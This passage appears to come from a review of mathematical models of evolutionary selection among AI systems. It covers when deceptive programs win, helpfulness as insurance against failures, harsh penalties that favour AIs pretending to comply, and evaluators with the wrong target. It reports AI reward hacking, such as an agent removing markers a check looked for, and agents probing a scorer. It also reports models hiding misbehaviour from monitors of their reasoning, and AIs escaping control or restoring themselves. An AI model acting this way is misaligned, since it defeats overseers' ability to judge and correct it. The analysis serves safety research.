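Detection can reverse the result. If evaluators catch some of the deceptive programs in each generation and give them no computing, the deceptive line with fitness 1.5 loses to the honest one once they catch more than about 7% of it. They would have to catch more than 26% of the line with fitness 1.9. Modest detection is therefore enough only when the deceptive program is bad at its job.

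Boudry would reject the premise that deception increases fitness. He quotes Eric Drexler's observation that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive. Harris's model assumes selection among whole programs, so it fits best where a company compares finished versions and builds on the winner. But user ratings put much the same pressure on the parameters of a single model when they helped make GPT-4o flatter its users. *Evolving Deception* (2026) also finds that deceptive strategies emerge and stabilise when self-improving language-model agents compete in a bidding game.

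Harris's model leaves out communication and alliances between AIs, and its AIs don't respond to how people or other AIs behave. Its programs also can't merge or reuse each other's code, although developers constantly combine and reuse code. The lack of strategic behavior seems the most serious omission, because AIs that reason about their graders don't need generations of selection to start deceiving them.

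### Helping people as insurance

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out when selection would favour such kindness.

AIs' dependence on people is not enough for selection to favour AIs that help people. People must also treat helpful AIs better than the rest. If an AI makes people richer, they can support more AIs of every kind, so its rivals share the benefit without the burden of helping.

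Copies of a model share parameters and data centres, so one fault can stop all of them at once, giving people a good opportunity to choose which to restore. Such a failure happens with probability p in each generation, which is roughly one cycle of training and release. In a generation without a failure, a self-directed instance uses all its resources to make copies, while a helpful one uses a fraction c of them to help people. After a failure, people restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.

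Suppose failures happen in 5% of generations and people always restore the right instances. A self-directed instance leaves 2 copies in a normal generation, helping reduces that number by 10%, and a restored instance leaves 1 copy after a failure. A lineage that never helps then leaves the most copies on average, 1.90 per instance, compared with 1.83 for one that helps half the time and 1.76 for one that always helps. But that lineage disappears at the first failure. Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of growth per generation, which is highest when half the instances help.

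AIs may also be able to restore themselves. Let h_A be the number of copies an instance can leave after a failure without human help, and h_H the number that human help adds. If people get it right more than half the time, selection favours a helpful share of

p/c − (1 − p) × [(1 − s) + h_A/h_H] / (2s − 1)

with negative results counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The rest is what an AI can get without paying for it, through people's mistakes or its own repairs.

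With the same numbers, if AIs can't restore themselves, the favoured share is 50% when people make no mistakes, 38% when they are right 90% of the time, and zero once their accuracy falls to 74%. Even if people make no mistakes, the share reaches zero once AIs can restore themselves about half as well as people can. Rarer failures make the conditions stricter. If failures happen in 2% of generations, at most 20% of instances help, and none do unless people are right more than 86% of the time.

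Rewards given in normal times work better, which supports Cowen's first idea. If people are right 90% of the time and a reward lets an instance make at least 12.5% more copies, the reward makes up for what the instance loses by helping, even without failures, and selection favours instances that always help.

GPT-4o's return in August 2025 was a small case of people restoring an AI system they liked. Users asked for it back because they were attached to it, which isn't the same as having benefited from it. In the mathematical model, restoring a system out of attachment is a mistake whenever attachment and benefit differ.

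### How the insurance can lapse

The conditions that favor helpfulness may not last. AIs might put resources into their own recovery, and once this protects them more than spending the same resources on helping people, selection abruptly eliminates helpfulness. A growing AI population could also have to share a fixed amount of help from humans, until each AI's share is too small to make helping people worthwhile.

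Another weakness is that whoever checks which AIs deserve restoring does the work alone, while everyone benefits. Lo and Zhao show that selection can eliminate the people who check. This part is hard to take literally, because checking is an inherited trait in the model and a human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations. A government or an insurance company could change its policy much faster than that. Even so, people do have an incentive to leave the checking to others.

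If self-directed activity harms people as much as helpful activity benefits them, at least half of AI activity must be helpful for AI to do more good than harm. A helpful share of 38% would survive selection but fall short of that threshold. In the model, AIs that can't recover from failures without people can't drive humanity to extinction, because a shrinking human population also weakens them. If AIs can recover and grow fast enough without human help, the human population can fall to zero.

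Chance can also affect the outcome. One set of 1,000 simulations began from identical conditions and differed only in when failures happened. Within ten human generations, helpfulness reached the level people needed in 52% of the runs. More failures early on slowed the AIs' growth and gave people time to become better at restoring them.

Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they considered illustrative. Selection favoured enough helpfulness in 2.4% of them, and in 36.4% when they added a normal reward of 20%. We can't read these figures as probabilities, because nobody has data on how often a failure stops a whole line of AIs, or how accurately people would choose which to restore. Companies also keep backups, so the failures in the model are more drastic than any so far.

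The insurance also depends on instances of the same lineage acting independently, so that some help while others don't. If they all act alike, selection favours a lineage that always helps or one that never does. In the example with perfect accuracy, helping then stops being worthwhile once AIs can restore themselves 16% as well as people can, compared with 53% when instances act independently. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of one model and coordinated closely, so the case where instances act alike may be closer to reality.

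### Why harsher penalties can backfire

People can also refuse to copy AIs they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI under this policy: one that is openly self-directed, one that complies, one that only appears to comply, and one that escapes human control.

Suppose honest compliance reduces an AI's copies by 10%, pretending to comply by 15% and escaping by 20%. Evaluators misjudge 10% of honest AIs and 10% of openly self-directed ones, and they never catch pretenders. If the penalty for being judged self-directed removes 10% of an AI's copies, the self-directed type wins. With a 30% penalty, honest compliance wins. With a 90% penalty, pretending wins, because evaluators sometimes penalize honest AIs by mistake but never penalize pretenders. Honest compliance wins only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

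Better evaluation widens that range far more than harsher penalties can. If the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, compliance wins at every penalty above 11%. But if the burden of pretending falls below about 11%, no penalty works at the original error rate. More capable AIs may well find pretending easier, so a fall in that burden is the main concern.

Something similar has already happened in training. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 result by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

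Even genuine compliance can fade once control ends. If people then restore and reward AIs without regard to how they behave, and helping reduces an AI's reproduction by 5% per generation, the ratio of always-helpful to self-directed AIs falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 AI generations. The decline can be slow if people still favour helpful AIs when restoring them after failures. In some simulations, the average helpful share stayed above 87% through the first human generation but was on course to fall to between 20% and 48%. Good behaviour soon after controls end is therefore weak evidence that it will last.

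### How fast different kinds of change can go

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three ways a population can respond to a changed environment. In their model, one of two actions succeeds in each generation, and only those who chose it reproduce. A lineage grows fastest when the share choosing an action equals that action's probability of success. One action's probability of success then jumps from 40% to 60%, when only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that is now best.

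| Kind of change | How behaviour changes | What decides whether a change is an improvement | Generations to remove 99% of the lost growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Some inherited types become more common | Reproduction in the environment | About 145 |
| Lamarckian | Individuals learn and pass on what they learned | The target of learning, alongside reproduction | 22 |
| Agent-directed | An AI generates a variant of itself, then learns | An outside evaluator and the target of learning, alongside reproduction | 6.2 |

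Most of the delay in the Darwinian model is the time the better type takes to spread. It gains only about 8% per generation, so it takes about 114 generations to go from one in 10,000 to half the population. Lamarckian change, named after the biologist Lamarck, who thought that organisms pass on acquired traits, avoids this delay because each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the best behaviour. In the agent-directed version, a variant first closes a random part of the gap, up to half, and learning then closes a tenth of what remains. With ten variants per generation and an evaluator choosing the best, the time falls to 3.9 generations.

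This order can change. If learning closes only 1% of the gap each time, Lamarckian change takes 223 generations, which is slower than Darwinian change. The model may also make the two faster kinds look better than they are, because every attempt in it moves in the right direction.

"Agent-directed" means only that the AI controls how many variants to try. The evaluator decides what counts as an improvement, and its target may be wrong. Suppose the evaluator and the learning process both aim for 50% when the best behaviour is 60%. By the evaluator's measure, the AI still removes 99% of the loss in about six generations. Measured against the best behaviour, it removes three quarters of the loss and then stops improving, and trying more variants only gets it to that point sooner.

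External selection can eventually correct the mistake, because lineages with the right behaviour still reproduce faster. Their advantage over the misdirected AI is only about 2% per generation, however, so a lineage that starts as one in 10,000 of the population needs about 450 generations to reach half of it. Selection cannot correct the mistake if a company has already replaced every version that behaved correctly.

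### Who controls copying

The models differ most in who decides which AIs get copied.

| | Harris | Lo and Zhao on coexistence | Lo and Zhao on adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over copying | People allocate all the computing | AIs copy themselves, and people can help or penalise them | The environment determines reproduction |
| Source of new designs | The AIs themselves | None, since existing types only change in number | Learning and AI-made variants, except in the Darwinian version |
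| Main danger | People reward deception | AIs stop needing people | The evaluator has the wrong target |

Harris's model is a breeder scenario in which things can go wrong without any AI escaping, because people control all the computing and use it to reward programs that fool them. The coexistence model is closer to an ecosystem, yet selection can favour AIs that help people if people judge accurately and the AIs still need them. Keeping control of copying is therefore not enough for safety, though losing some of it isn't immediately fatal.

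Control also has two separate parts, choosing which programs get copied and being able to stop all of them. Boudry notes that researchers who let digital organisms evolve without human selection still keep them in sandboxes. These researchers no longer choose which organisms get copied, but they can still turn the computer off. In the coexistence model, the dangerous case is when humans lose both parts of control.

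### Objective tests or human judges

Harris argues that if human judgment decides which AIs get computing power, selection favours AIs that seem useful to people. Harris therefore suggests selecting AIs by their performance on well-defined computational tasks, which could remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators. Harris acknowledges that automatic tests would still allow reward hacking, in which AIs get high scores in ways the designers didn't intend.

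That concession matters more than it seems to, because Harris's proof also works when the deception is aimed at a program instead of a person. If the gain from fooling a program adds to fitness in the same way, selection raises that gain to its maximum just as surely. One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents got a perfect score by removing the markers that an automatic check looked for. Many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how an automatic scorer worked.

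Objective tests that leave little room for tricks, such as exact checks, have an advantage over human judges. Engineers can repair a faulty test for every later candidate, but they can't so easily repair a human judge's weakness for confident answers. Human judges can also reward skill at fooling people, which is especially dangerous because people would have to notice if something went wrong. But if people read the logs of an objective test and reject whatever looks like cheating, an AI that cheats on the test also gains from deceiving them.

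The coexistence model suggests a more basic objection to Harris's advice. In that model, selection never favours costly help to people if they restore and reward AIs regardless of how the AIs behave, so somebody or something has to identify the helpful ones. An objective test can do this for work such as making a program run faster, but nobody has one for whether an AI has been good for its users. If developers select only on what they can test, they give AIs no evolutionary reason to be good for people in other ways.

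A possible compromise is to rank AIs by objective tests and let human judges only accept or reject them. In the earlier example, if both programs pass the judges, only capability affects their ranking. The honest program then scores 1.4 to the deceptive one's 1.0, and the deceptive line falls from half the population to about 0.1% in 20 generations. However, a program that should be rejected can still get accepted by fooling the judges, so they have to be good at recognising the worst candidates, even if they are poor at ranking the rest.
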